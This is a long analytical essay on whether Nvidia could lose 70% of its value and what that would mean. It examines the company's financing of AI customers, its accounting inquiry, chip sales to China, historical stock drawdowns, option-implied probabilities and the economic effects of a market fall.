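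The guarantees are the largest item, but their $118 billion total is a maximum, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Up to $105 billion of it supports an OpenAI data center campus that the developer SB Energy is building in Ohio. Nvidia would have to cover parts of OpenAI's rent and power bills if OpenAI defaulted. The guarantees take effect in nine phases as the buildings open, starting in fiscal 2029 (mostly calendar 2028). They shrink as OpenAI pays its rent and end early if it earns a good enough credit rating.

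In return, the campus must use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. The leases cover about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. If each gigawatt needs $30 billion of Nvidia's products, as in the 2025 plan, the campus would bring in about $128 billion of sales. Nvidia is therefore risking up to $105 billion to secure those sales. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Nvidia originally considered risking as much as $250 billion. Nvidia kept an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts.

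Baker also mentions loans, without giving a total. The clearest sign of lending in Nvidia's accounts is the time it allows customers to pay. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, calculated that the average rose from 45 to 60 days in one quarter. At July's rate of sales, the extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion of credit. But Nvidia says it offers long payment terms, from 90 days to a year, only to customers with strong credit ratings. This credit may have persuaded some of them to order sooner, but it isn't keeping weak companies in business.

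### What share of sales this could explain

Nvidia had revenue of $177.8 billion in the six months to July 2026. About 52% came from hyperscalers, which buy chips with their own cash and borrowing. Another 41% came from all other data center customers, including neoclouds, AI developers, governments and ordinary companies. The remaining 8% came mostly from products such as gaming and workstation chips. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

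Nvidia's $42.4 billion of share purchases equal 24% of that revenue, but they would account for that much of its sales only if every dollar came back as a chip order. That is unlikely, because AI developers also spend money on staff and electricity and keep some in reserve, and some of the companies may not buy Nvidia's chips at all. If half the money came back, the purchases would account for 12% of sales.

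The rental promises, worth about $6 billion a year over six years, could add to this. By the earlier estimate, $100 billion of chips that last six years must bring in $38.3 billion a year for a cloud company, so $6 billion a year would be enough for about $16 billion of chips. That is another 9% of the six months' sales, if the neoclouds received the chips in that time. The Ohio guarantees add nothing yet, because the campus isn't open.

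Together, the share purchases and rental promises could account for roughly 12% to 33% of sales. This range excludes purchases that lenders financed because Nvidia's backing reassured them, which nobody outside the companies can measure. Under the OpenAI plan, each dollar from Nvidia would have accompanied three dollars of chip purchases. At that ratio, $42.4 billion would support $127 billion of sales, far more than the $72.5 billion in sales to all non-hyperscale data center customers. Those customers' entire 41% share is therefore a more useful upper limit, though it certainly includes many that never needed help.

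That makes it hard to accept Baker's claim that the bulk of Nvidia's chips went to companies it subsidized. The claim could be true only if some sales to hyperscalers also count as subsidized. One reason to count them is that Microsoft buys chips with its own money but rents many of them to AI developers that have taken money from Nvidia. The customer categories also aren't entirely clear-cut. In the July quarter, Nvidia moved one unnamed company into the hyperscale group because its business model had changed.

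But the same reasoning works in Nvidia's favor. Microsoft was CoreWeave's biggest customer when Tully wrote, so a hyperscaler's credit backed many of CoreWeave's purchases. Some customers even finance Nvidia through advance payments, which totaled $15.6 billion in the six months to July.

Evidence from the October quarter suggests that most of the demand would survive with less support. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, reports that Nvidia tightened its financing terms. Sales to the non-hyperscale group still rose 18% from the previous quarter, compared with 23% for hyperscalers, and the group's share of data center revenue slipped only from 45.3% to 44.1%. One quarter is weak evidence, since many customers had probably arranged their financing beforehand. Tunguz sees a dilemma for Nvidia because the hyperscalers, which don't need its money, are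 designing chips to replace its own, while the neoclouds and developers that do need it mostly aren't.

Nvidia also depends on a small number of direct buyers. Three accounted for 44% of its revenue in the six months to July. At the end of July, five owed 70% of what customers had yet to pay Nvidia, so a payment problem at one company could delay billions of dollars. Direct buyers can be server makers that pass the chips on, and these figures don't measure how many companies ultimately use them.

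### The comparison with Lucent

Critics often compare Nvidia with the telecom equipment makers of the late 1990s, which lent new phone and internet companies money to buy equipment. Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, had promised its customers about $8 billion of credit by 2000, roughly a quarter of its yearly sales. It had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one customer, Winstar, which went bankrupt in 2001. Lucent's yearly sales fell by almost two-thirds between 2000 and 2002.

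Nvidia's $298 billion is about 70% of the revenue it expects in fiscal 2027. Without the Ohio guarantees, the total is $193 billion, or 46%. By either measure, Nvidia has more at stake relative to its sales than Lucent did.

Nvidia can also afford to lose much more. If all its shares in other companies became worthless, it would lose about one and a half quarters' profit at the October rate. Losing the full $298 billion would wipe out a little over four and a half quarters' profit, but Nvidia would probably survive.

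AI companies are also using the chips they buy, whereas Nortel and Lucent, Tully writes, lent to struggling companies that were piling up unused equipment. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* cited high rental prices as a sign that computing capacity was still scarce, and welcomed Nvidia's explanation of its guarantees.

In other respects, Nvidia's position is worse than Lucent's was. Lucent was a lender, and a bankrupt company repays lenders before shareholders. Nvidia mostly owns shares, so it would be among the last to get anything back. A slump that reduced Nvidia's sales and triggered its guarantees would also lower the value of the shares it holds in AI companies. Spare AI chips also become outdated, unlike spare fiber-optic cable, which can still be put to use years later.

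### The accounting inquiry and the missing report

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, is investigating Nvidia. *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) summarizes what is publicly known, which comes from unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal revealed the civil investigation on November 17 and reported that it covers whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors. Three days later Reuters, citing two people briefed on the matter, reported that enforcement staff were examining possible accounting issues. The New York Times confirmed the investigation through its own sources, one of whom called it early and said it might not lead to civil charges.

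Neither Reuters nor the Times could say which accounting issues the SEC was examining, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* reports that the Journal couldn't establish the precise focus either. The SEC declined to comment to Reuters, and Nvidia didn't respond to Reuters or the Times. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and many end without action. None of these reports describes evidence that Nvidia invented sales.

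Under American accounting rules, if a company pays a customer more than the customer's goods or shares are worth, it must generally subtract the excess from revenue as a discount. No one has reported that Nvidia overpaid chip buyers for their shares, but if a tenth of its $42.4 billion of share purchases had been such overpayment, its revenue for the six months would have been too high by $4.2 billion, or 2.4%.

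Separately, Nvidia missed the December 4 deadline for its full quarterly report. This was its first such delay since September 2006, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). Three days earlier, Kress, the chief financial officer, had told a conference that Nvidia still expected to file on time. The rules allow five extra days, so Nvidia had until December 9. The report was still outstanding on December 7.

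In its notice to the SEC, Nvidia blamed "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, meaning flaws serious enough that a large error in its accounts could go unnoticed. According to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, Nvidia admitted that senior managers had set a poor example and failed to report personal relationships as company policy required. It also told investors not to rely on earlier assurances about its controls, including those from its auditor, PwC. According to News Made Clear's *Nvidia shares fall as filing delay exposes financial control weaknesses* (2026), Nvidia maintains that the weaknesses caused no errors in its published accounts.

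Undisclosed relationships with customers matter to a company's accounts. Nvidia's board has hired outside lawyers to examine Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has faced questions about chips reaching China. The lawyers are also examining former Nvidia sales chief Ajay Puri's relationship with a former sales leader at the server maker Super Micro Computer. The board hasn't announced any conclusions.

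### How many chips reach China

American export controls bar Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia says the older data center chips it shipped there made up less than 1% of data center revenue in the July quarter, or under $0.9 billion. Baker cites an estimate that sales to China were as high as 20% of the total, which would be about $19 billion for the quarter. The estimate came from a short seller, an investor who profits when a company's shares fall, and Nvidia disputes it.

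The two figures probably don't measure the same thing. Nvidia counts the chips it knowingly ships to China, while a critic can also count chips that middlemen resell there. Smuggling certainly occurs, and Huang acknowledged it at a Senate hearing on December 3, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). But his acknowledgment doesn't show how many chips reached China that way, or that Nvidia knew about particular sales.

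Nvidia's breakdown of revenue by region can't settle the dispute. In 2025 the company switched from reporting revenue by customers' billing addresses to reporting it by the location of their headquarters, and Singapore no longer appeared on the list. The Times reported that the change followed its October 2025 article about Megaspeed. The Financial Times reported that revenue booked through Singapore had risen 70% to $104 billion by the time Nvidia stopped disclosing it.

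There is an innocent explanation for the change, although its timing looks suspicious. Nvidia had already told investors that many customers handled their invoices through Singapore but received the chips elsewhere. A large Singapore figure could therefore mislead readers, and the location of customers' headquarters may better show who is buying, though it doesn't show where the chips go either.

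In the July quarter, Nvidia reported $7.9 billion of revenue from customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong, about 8% of the total and 73% more than in the previous quarter. Some of that revenue may have come from gaming chips, or from chips in servers that Chinese companies sold abroad. Customers based outside the United States, Taiwan and China bought only $1.3 billion of products directly, but a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips from a Taiwanese server maker would be counted under Taiwan.

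Nvidia's revenue from Taiwanese customers more than doubled in one quarter, to $27 billion, while its American revenue fell by almost $4 billion. This may be because American cloud companies ordered more of their servers through Taiwanese manufacturers. But Nvidia is now rechecking whether certain shipments of restricted products in Taiwan broke American rules, and whether they affect its accounts. It hasn't said how much those shipments were worth.

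### What the outcomes would mean for demand

If the SEC takes no action and Nvidia files its report without changing earlier results, the reported sales will stand, but investors will still have to judge how many of them depended on Nvidia's help. If regulators instead decide that Nvidia should have counted some support as discounts, its past revenue will shrink. Customers will have received just as many chips, but demand for that many existed only at a lower price.

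Illegal sales to China would raise a different problem, because Nvidia couldn't count on keeping them. Chinese buyers want the chips and presumably pay full price, so Baker thinks these sales matter more for profit than their share of revenue suggests. If the short seller is right and the sales stop, Nvidia would need new buyers for up to a fifth of its output.

In the worst case, Nvidia loses those sales and also has to stop supporting its customers. Adding 20% of sales to the upper estimate of 33% gives slightly more than half. Justifying a share price 70% below the October high would take roughly a lasting drop of that size, along with lower profit margins. But this worst case assumes that the short seller is right, that every dollar Nvidia invested came back as orders, and that no one else wants the chips.

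The last condition is the least realistic for now. While chips are scarce, Nvidia could probably sell many of the freed chips to other buyers. That will be harder if supply has caught up with demand when the Ohio campus opens, and by then Nvidia's guarantees to OpenAI will have started to take effect.

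## How often leading shares fall 70%

Galloway's precedent for a huge fall in Nvidia's shares was Amazon in the dot-com bust. Benzinga's report of the podcast puts Amazon's fall at 97%, which is slightly too high. Amazon's shares closed at $106.69 in December 1999 and at $5.97 in the autumn of 2001, a drop of 94%, which leaves an investor with twice as much money as a 97% drop. *Drawdowns and Recoveries* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2025), a study for Morgan Stanley, gives 95% because it uses the highest and lowest prices within each day. Amazon regained its old high in October 2009, eight years after the low and almost ten after the peak.

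### What the fallen leaders earned

The table uses closing prices, adjusted for later share splits. The P/E uses profit for the financial year in which the shares peaked.

| Company | High | Low | Fall | Years from low to recovery | P/E at the high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $5.33, December 1999 | $0.30, autumn 2001 | 94% | 8 | none (it made a loss) |
| Cisco | $80, March 2000 | $8.60, October 2002 | 89% | 23 | about 220 |
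| Intel | $75, August 2000 | $13, October 2002 | 82% | not recovered by the end of 2025 | about 50 |
| Nvidia | $0.60, January 2002 | $0.06, October 2002 | 90% | 4 | about 70 |
| Nvidia | $0.98, October 2007 | $0.15, November 2008 | 85% | 7.5 | about 30 |
| Nvidia | $7.23, October 2018 | $3.18, December 2018 | 56% | 1 | about 44 |
| Nvidia | $33.38, November 2021 | $11.23, October 2022 | 66% | less than 1 | about 87 |
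| Meta | $382, September 2021 | $89, November 2022 | 77% | 1 | about 28 |
| Tesla | $410, November 2021 | $108, January 2023 | 74% | 2 | about 250 |

(Russell Investments puts Tesla's fall at 68%, but the closing prices give 74%.)

Amazon is a poor match for Nvidia. It lost about $720 million in 1999 on sales of $1.6 billion, so investors had no profits to help them judge when the shares had become cheap. In that respect it was more like OpenAI. But Amazon's sales kept growing while its shares collapsed, so Nvidia's growing sales don't rule out a similar fall.

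Cisco is a closer match for Nvidia because it was profitable and sold the equipment for a boom, but its shares were far more expensive relative to its profits. With unchanged profits, an 89% fall would only have brought Cisco's P/E down from 220 to about 24, roughly Nvidia's P/E at its October 2026 high.

Intel had a more ordinary P/E of 50, and most of the fall in its share price came from lower profits. Its profit per share dropped 70% between 2000 and 2002, while its P/E dropped to just under 30. Intel was then the leading chipmaker, and its customers could postpone their purchases, as Nvidia's can.

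The cases most like Nvidia's today are Meta in 2021 and Nvidia itself in 2007. Both were very profitable, and their P/Es of about 30 were only a little higher than Nvidia's in October 2026. Nvidia earned about $800 million in the year to January 2008 and lost $30 million in the next, when the financial crisis cut demand and it had to pay for faulty laptop chips. Even without a financial crisis, Meta's profit per share fell 38% in 2022, and its P/E fell from 28 to 10 because investors disliked its spending on virtual reality and doubted its future growth.

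So a dominant company with large profits and a moderate P/E can lose more than 70% of its value. The table can't show how often this happens, because it includes only well-known companies whose shares fell a long way.

### Grantham's forecast of a larger fall

Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the investment firm GMO, used the Amazon comparison to support a gloomier forecast. Kim (2026) reports in *Billionaire who called dot-com crash warns of 'major collapse'* that Grantham called AI "the biggest bubble in history" on a podcast in June 2026. He expected it to burst "certainly within a few years". According to Quartz (2026), he considered 2000 the closest parallel and used Amazon's fall, which he put at 92%, to illustrate the risk even for companies that eventually succeed. A 92% fall would take a $200 share to $16, compared with $60 after a 70% fall. In January, ThinkAdvisor (2026) quoted his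 guess that "Nvidia will lead it down". He expected several of the fallen companies to dominate again.

Grantham argues that the most important inventions cause the biggest bubbles, because everyone can see their promise and invests at once. His example is the railroads, which transformed the economy but ruined many of their early investors. He also thinks American shares were already overpriced before the AI boom. Fortune (2026) describes his theory of a "bubble within a bubble": the S&P 500 was correcting in 2022 and had fallen about 25% when ChatGPT's release sent prices up again. He sees SpaceX's stock market listing, at a valuation of about $2 trillion, as typical of a market near its peak.

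His most relevant reason for Nvidia is his view that AI is turning former technology monopolies into fierce competitors (Lichtenberg, 2026). If he is right, the hyperscalers will earn less and have less to spend on chips, and Nvidia may also have to cut its prices. His other reasons could explain why AI shares might fall, but not why they would fall by 92% rather than 40%.

The Miami Herald credits Grantham with warnings before Japan's crash in 1989, the dot-com bust and the financial crisis of 2008, but adds a caveat about his timing. He says the first of the two current bubbles was already dangerous in 2021. The S&P 500 ended that year at 4,766 and stood at 7,317 on November 17, 2026, so an investor who sold at the end of 2021 missed a 54% gain, plus dividends.

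### How common such falls are

Mauboussin and Callahan measured the largest fall in each of 6,582 American stocks between 1985 and 2024. The median fall was 85% and took two and a half years from peak to trough. Adding up their counts shows that 74% of the stocks lost at least 70% at some point. The true rate is higher, because the study left out companies that went bankrupt or otherwise stopped trading after their fall. But many of the companies were tiny, because the study included any that had ever been worth $1 million.

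Among stocks that traded throughout the 40 years, 12 of the 20 with the highest returns lost at least 70% at some point, including Apple, Home Depot and Eli Lilly. Shares in the six companies that had created the most wealth for shareholders, including Nvidia, fell an average of 80% at their worst.

Stocks that fell further were less likely to recover. Among those whose worst fall was between 70% and 75%, 62% regained their old high, taking 3.4 years on average from the low. Only 16% of those that lost 95% or more did so. That makes Grantham's forecast much worse for a long-term shareholder than Galloway's.

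These figures cover up to 40 years, whereas Galloway's June 2026 forecast, made three months after the Moody's podcast, covers only two. Assuming that the average company was in the sample for 20 years and that its risk never changed, a 74% chance over 20 years equals roughly 13% in any two-year period. Nvidia's own history gives a similar rate. Its shares have fallen more than 70% twice in the almost 28 years since it listed, or in about one of every seven two-year periods. But Nvidia was a much smaller company during those falls, and depended mainly on video games and personal computers.

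J.P. Morgan's *The Agony and the Ecstasy* (2014), by the strategist Michael Cembalest, examined lasting falls in the shares of 13,000 companies that had belonged to the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, between 1980 and 2014. It counted a loss as catastrophic if a share fell at least 70% from its peak and eventually remained at least 60% below it. By that definition, 40% of the companies had a catastrophic loss. The rate was highest in information technology, at 57%, compared with 13% in utilities.

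Cembalest calls these losses permanent, but some were only very long. His example of a company that survived the technology collapse is Cisco, which was still down 67% in 2014 and therefore met his definition. It regained its record close 11 years later. (He puts its worst fall at 86%, which is what month-end prices give.)

High odds for a single stock don't imply a crash in the whole market. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Cembalest had said on Galloway's podcast that he was skeptical of a 40% market fall, though he thought a major selloff was inevitable. The S&P 500's worst fall in the 40 years Mauboussin and Callahan studied was 58%, far less than the median worst fall for single stocks.

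### Crashes after steep rises

Nvidia's share price had risen very fast, which sets it apart from a randomly chosen company. The economist Eugene Fama had argued that nobody can identify a bubble in advance. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested whether steep rises lead to crashes. They looked for American industries whose shares had risen by a given percentage in two years, both in absolute terms and compared with the whole market. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the following two years.

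| Industry's rise over two years | Cases, 1928–2012 | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| at least 50% | 168 | 20% |
| at least 75% | 77 | 36% |
| at least 100% | 40 | 53% |
| at least 125% | 21 | 76% |
| at least 150% | 15 | 80% |

For comparison, the average chance of a crash in any two-year period was 14%. In other countries, 50% of the 107 industries that had doubled went on to crash.

Nvidia's shares doubled in two years, from about $88 in March 2024 to $180 in March 2026. The market also rose, so Nvidia's gain relative to the market was less than 100%. If Nvidia were an industry, it would belong somewhere between the first and third rows. At its record close of $239.24 on October 6, 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia Reports in About an Hour*), its two-year gain was about 90%, which would put it in a similar place. Its shares had risen most steeply earlier, in 2023 and 2024.

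A 70% fall is much rarer than a crash by this definition. Only three of the 40 industries that doubled lost more than 70% within two years: electronic equipment (which includes chipmakers) after 1999, steel after 2007 and coal after 2008. But a single company can fall much further than its industry. In 2002 Nvidia lost 90% while an index of large chip companies lost 65%.

Greenwood and colleagues also found that a rise was more likely to end in a crash when volatility had increased, when the rise had accelerated and when more companies had issued new shares. The last finding partly supports Grantham's worry about SpaceX's listing. Sales growth didn't help predict American crashes, which makes Nvidia's growth less reassuring than it seems.

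Even a correct warning was hard to profit from, because prices in the 21 American cases that crashed rose another 30% on average before they peaked. Across all 40 cases, the average return over the following two years was about zero, because gains in industries that kept rising offset the crashes. The sample also provides less evidence than 40 independent cases would, because many of the cases belong to the same few booms, including four from the late 1990s.

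### What option prices implied

Option prices give a different kind of estimate, based on what traders paid to protect themselves against a fall. A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, until a set date. It becomes valuable if the share falls below that price, so puts cost more when traders expect large movements.

Volatility measures how much a share's price moves, as the standard deviation of its yearly returns. A volatility of 50% means typical daily moves of about 3%. Morgan Stanley's *Confronting the Concentrated Equity Challenge and Measuring Drawdown Vulnerability* puts the average volatility of large American companies' shares since 2014 at 37%, compared with 15% for their index. Implied volatility is the volatility at which a standard pricing formula gives an option's market price.

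The same formula gives the chance that a share will end below a chosen price:

Chance = N(−d₂)

d₂ = [ln(S/K) + (r − σ²/2) × T] ÷ (σ × √T)

S is today's price, K the chosen price, r the interest rate, σ the volatility and T the time in years. N is the proportion of a bell curve below a given number. For a 70% fall, K is 30% of S, so ln(S/K) is 1.204. With 50% volatility and 4% interest over one year, d₂ is (1.204 + 0.04 − 0.125) ÷ 0.5, or 2.24, and the chance of ending at least 70% lower is about 1%. Over two years, d₂ falls to 1.46 and the chance rises to 7%.

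The next table repeats the calculation with Nvidia's actual implied volatility. The March figure comes from AlphaQuery's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2026) and is for the day before Galloway's podcast episode came out. The November figures come from Options Analysis Suite's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) IV/HV History* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Implied volatility | Chance of ending 70% lower in one year | In two years |
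|---|---|---|---|
| March 18 | 42.65% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| November 19 | 52.7% | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| November 20 | 72.2% | 8.7% | 23% |

When Galloway spoke, option prices implied that Nvidia had about a one in 30 chance of being 70% lower two years later. By November 20, the day Reuters reported that regulators were examining possible accounting issues, that chance had risen to almost one in four.

That last figure is probably much too high. The two-year chance more than doubled overnight because the formula applies a volatility of 72.2% to the full two years, although that number comes from options that expire within weeks. Longer-dated options had lower implied volatility that day because traders expected the turmoil to ease. A volatility of around 50%, which gives a 7% chance, is more reasonable for two years. Option prices may also have changed since then. *Das gab es noch nie!* (2026), published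 on November 24, reports record trading of 11 million Nvidia options after Huang's return.

In March the error may have been in the opposite direction. AlphaQuery put implied volatility at 36% for ten-day options and 43% for 90-day options, so traders expected more movement later. Implied volatility may have been higher still for two-year options.

The November calculation also starts from a price that had already fallen. Nvidia's price in the November 20 data was $128.61, and another 70% fall would take the shares to about $39. A further fall of 43%, to $73, would leave them 70% below the October high of $243.40. With 50% volatility, the chance of ending below $73 is 17% after one year and 29% after two.

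The formula has other limits:

- It measures the chance that the price will be below the chosen level on the final day. A share that falls 70% and then recovers doesn't count. With 50% volatility, the chance of reaching that level at any time in two years is about 13%, not 7%.
- It assumes that shares grow at the interest rate on average, but investors usually expect more. If Nvidia's expected return is 10% a year, the 7% chance becomes 5%. Traders also pay extra for protection against a crash, so option prices tend to exaggerate the danger.
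- It leaves out sudden jumps. On November 6, according to Options Analysis Suite's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Volatility Skew* (2026), options with strike prices near the share price of $187 had an implied volatility of 57.1%. For a put with a strike price of $80 that expired on December 18, it was 96.9%. The first number makes a fall below $80 in those six weeks a one in 130,000 event, while the second makes it about one in 140.

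Traders also can't price in news that nobody expects. In August 2026, *Nvidia shares face $280B swing after earnings, Options show* (The News International) reported that options implied a move of only 5.4% after Nvidia's results. By the November report, Phillips put the figure at 7% to 8.5%, although the shares had moved 4.0% on average after the previous eight reports. Traders were already nervous before Huang resigned on November 12. Nvidia's implied volatility had jumped from 46.5% to 62.5% on November 5, according to Options Analysis Suite.

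The March option prices and the historical record are comparable only if both count a 70% fall at any time within two years. On that basis, the probability implied by the options rises from 3.4% to about 6%, roughly half the 13% for Mauboussin and Callahan's stocks. Some of the gap arises because their sample contains many small companies and counts falls from a peak, whereas Nvidia was already below its previous high in March. A reasonable estimate at the time of the podcast was therefore between 6% and 13%.

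## Whether a fall in Nvidia would hurt everyone

A 70% fall in Nvidia has around a one in ten chance, and Galloway said that if it happens, "everyone's going to feel it." Nvidia is too small to have that effect by itself, so whether he is right depends on how much else falls at the same time.

### Which companies make up the 40%

Galloway says AI companies make up 40% of the S&P 500, but that seems to be the share of the ten biggest companies of any kind, as in his October 2025 essay. The ten included two companies outside technology, the bank JPMorgan Chase and Berkshire Hathaway, which owns insurers and a railroad. The table uses approximate index weights from the end of September 2025.

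| Companies counted | Share of the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Broadcom, Tesla, Berkshire Hathaway and JPMorgan Chase | 40% |
| The same without Berkshire Hathaway and JPMorgan Chase | 37% |
| Also without Apple and Tesla | 28% |
| Nvidia and Broadcom, which design AI chips | 11% |
| Nvidia | 8% |

Counting Apple and Tesla as AI companies is debatable, since they still earn most of their money from phones and cars. A broader list could add Oracle and the chipmaker AMD. But even the 28% includes Amazon's retail business and Google's search engine, which would survive an AI bust. So 40% is a fair estimate of the weight of big technology companies, but it overstates how much of the index depends on AI.

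Another figure of about 40% is easy to confuse with Galloway's. Jason Furman (2026) calculates in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* that seven companies account for about 40% of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch, which is a share of the growth rather than of the total value.

### What Nvidia does to the index

The S&P 500 weights companies by market capitalization, so a company's direct effect on the index is its weight multiplied by its fall. If Nvidia's weight is 7%, a 70% fall in its shares takes 4.9% off the index. A 50% fall across the 40% of the index that Galloway cites would take off 20%, or 14% if only the narrower 28% fell.

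A 7% weight for Nvidia is slightly low for October 2026. At its high, the company was worth about $5.9 trillion, or 7.4% of Baker's $80 trillion figure for all American shares. Its weight in the S&P 500 was higher, perhaps 9%, because the index leaves out smaller companies. At 9%, a 70% fall in Nvidia would take about 6% off the index.

Between October 6 and November 20, 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% and the S&P 500 fell 11.6%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Nvidia's fall accounts for only 3 to 4 percentage points of the index's decline. The other companies in the index fell 8% or 9% on average.

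That average could hide a big difference between AI companies and the rest. If the other companies in Galloway's 40% fell by a quarter and the remaining 60% of the index didn't move, the S&P 500 would also have lost about 11.6%. This may be close to what happened. In early November, the economist Paul Krugman wrote in *After the Bubble Bursts* (2026) that hyperscalers' shares had fallen 27% from their peak.

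If the S&P 500 always moved in the same proportion to Nvidia as it did over those seven weeks, a 70% fall in Nvidia would come with a 17% fall in the index. Seven weeks are too short to establish a rule, and Nvidia had troubles of its own that didn't affect other companies. But a 17% fall across all American shares would destroy almost $14 trillion of wealth, compared with $4.1 trillion if only Nvidia fell.

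### How a fall reaches people who own no shares

Households that lose money on shares tend to spend less, which economists call the wealth effect. In Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn cites a Federal Reserve study that estimated the effect at 3.4 cents of yearly spending per dollar of wealth in 2000 and 2.6 cents in 2019. The study attributes the decline to the growing concentration of wealth, since rich households change their spending less when their wealth changes.

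American shares lost about $3 trillion in the first week of November. Chinn calculates that this would reduce annual spending of $22.5 trillion by $80 billion. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), Chinn cites an estimate by the economists Bigot and Espic that rising share prices produced about half of the growth in American consumption in 2025.

A fall in Nvidia could also hurt the economy by reducing investment. If cloud companies stop building data centers, the builders and equipment makers lose orders. But GDP counts only what a country produces at home, so a $100 server from Taiwan adds $100 to American investment and subtracts $100 as an import. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra data center spending goes on imports. The import share is close to 90% for computers but only about 10% for construction. By the third quarter of 2026 this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier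 trend, and about 1 percentage point of that went abroad. He estimates that the buildout had raised American GDP by only 0.3%.

An end to the boom might also help some other industries. The boom keeps interest rates higher than they would otherwise be, which holds back housing. Private investment outside data centers and their equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. If rates came down, some of that investment could return, though probably not as soon as data center work stopped.

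### Why Furman expects a modest loss and Baker a recession

Furman chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, and Jared Bernstein chaired President Biden's. Both discussed the boom with Krugman on November 12, the day Huang resigned. Baker responded in two essays the following week.

Furman bases his forecast on FRB/US, a 284-equation model of the American economy that the Federal Reserve's staff has used since 1996. In his simulation, the data center boom and the rise in AI shares had together raised GDP by 0.6% and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. If both reversed, growth would be about half a point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, which Furman describes as "nothing resembling a recession".

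Baker interprets Furman's central case as a $10 trillion stock market loss. If people spend 3 cents less for each dollar of wealth lost, spending would fall by $300 billion, or roughly 1% of GDP. In his second essay, *Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (2026), Baker considers a 30% fall in the whole market, which would destroy $24 trillion of wealth and cut spending by $720 billion. He thinks this would almost certainly cause a recession if AI investment also collapsed.

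The table shows how much the answer depends on the two inputs. It takes American GDP as $32 trillion.

| Wealth lost | At 1 cent | At 2 cents | At 3 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.1 trillion (only Nvidia falls, by 70%) | $41 billion (0.1% of GDP) | $83 billion (0.3%) | $124 billion (0.4%) |
| $10 trillion (Furman's central case) | $100 billion (0.3%) | $200 billion (0.6%) | $300 billion (0.9%) |
| $24 trillion (Baker's 30% fall) | $240 billion (0.8%) | $480 billion (1.5%) | $720 billion (2.3%) |

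Baker expects a larger fall because he thinks enthusiasm for AI has inflated the price of nearly every stock. The market's P/E is about 40 by Robert Shiller's measure, which compares prices with average profits over the previous ten years. That is close to its peak in 2000, and in the crash that followed even McDonald's stock fell almost 70%. Furman objects that the measure relies on past profits, while profits have recently risen to records.

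On Baker's own figures for current profits, the size of a fall depends mainly on which P/E investors will accept. Companies earned just under $3.4 trillion after tax in 2025, so an $80 trillion market has a P/E of about 24. If profits stayed the same and the P/E dropped to 20, shares would lose 15%, or $12 trillion, which is close to Furman's case. Baker considers a P/E of 14.3 more normal historically, which would mean a loss of 39%, or $31 trillion.

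He also counts losses that Americans wouldn't bear. The Nightly's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand*, a reprint from The Economist, puts foreigners' exposure to American shares at $18 trillion. Excluding those holdings, a 30% fall would cost Americans about $19 trillion. If they cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend about $560 billion less, or 1.7% of GDP. The Economist estimated a cut of 1.6% and thought that was enough to cause a recession. Excluding foreigners' losses also reduces the $14 trillion loss that might accompany a 70% fall in Nvidia to between $10 trillion and $11 trillion, almost exactly Furman's case.

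The size of the wealth effect matters even more than the size of the fall in share prices. Baker reports that Furman now thinks the effect has been only about 1 cent per dollar since the pandemic, because share prices have soared without making consumption an unusually large part of GDP. At 1 cent, even Baker's $24 trillion loss would reduce spending less than Furman's $10 trillion loss would at 3 cents.

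Baker answers that homeowners may think of their housing costs as spending, although economists classify buying a home as investment. Since the pandemic, the cost of buying a home has risen about 20% more than rents. If the extra cost counted as consumption, it would add $530 billion, or 1.6% of GDP, and the wealth effect would look much closer to 3 cents. Baker calls this idea speculative. If it is right, a crash would hit house prices as well as shops and restaurants.

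Mitra and Rapach, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, provide stronger evidence against Furman. In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (2026), they estimate that consumption has become more responsive to the stock market over time, and they project historically large drops in consumption if the S&P 500 fell by 25%, 35% or 50%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the decline from 3.4 to 2.6 cents. Chinn estimates that shares have risen from 26% of household wealth in 2000 to 31% now, so the same percentage fall in the market wipes out a larger share of household wealth.

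Bernstein is more worried about debt. In the conversation Krugman (2026) published as *bubbel trubbel*, Bernstein calls AI "probably a bubble" and points to the industry's heavy borrowing. According to Raw Story's *‘Terrifies me’: Economists reveal what Trump may do in coming tech meltdown* (2026), he thinks opaque loans and circular financing could make a bust worse. Furman's simulation can't rule this out, because it models a bust as roughly a boom in reverse. But a bust, unlike a boom, can leave loans unpaid and force lenders to refuse credit to businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

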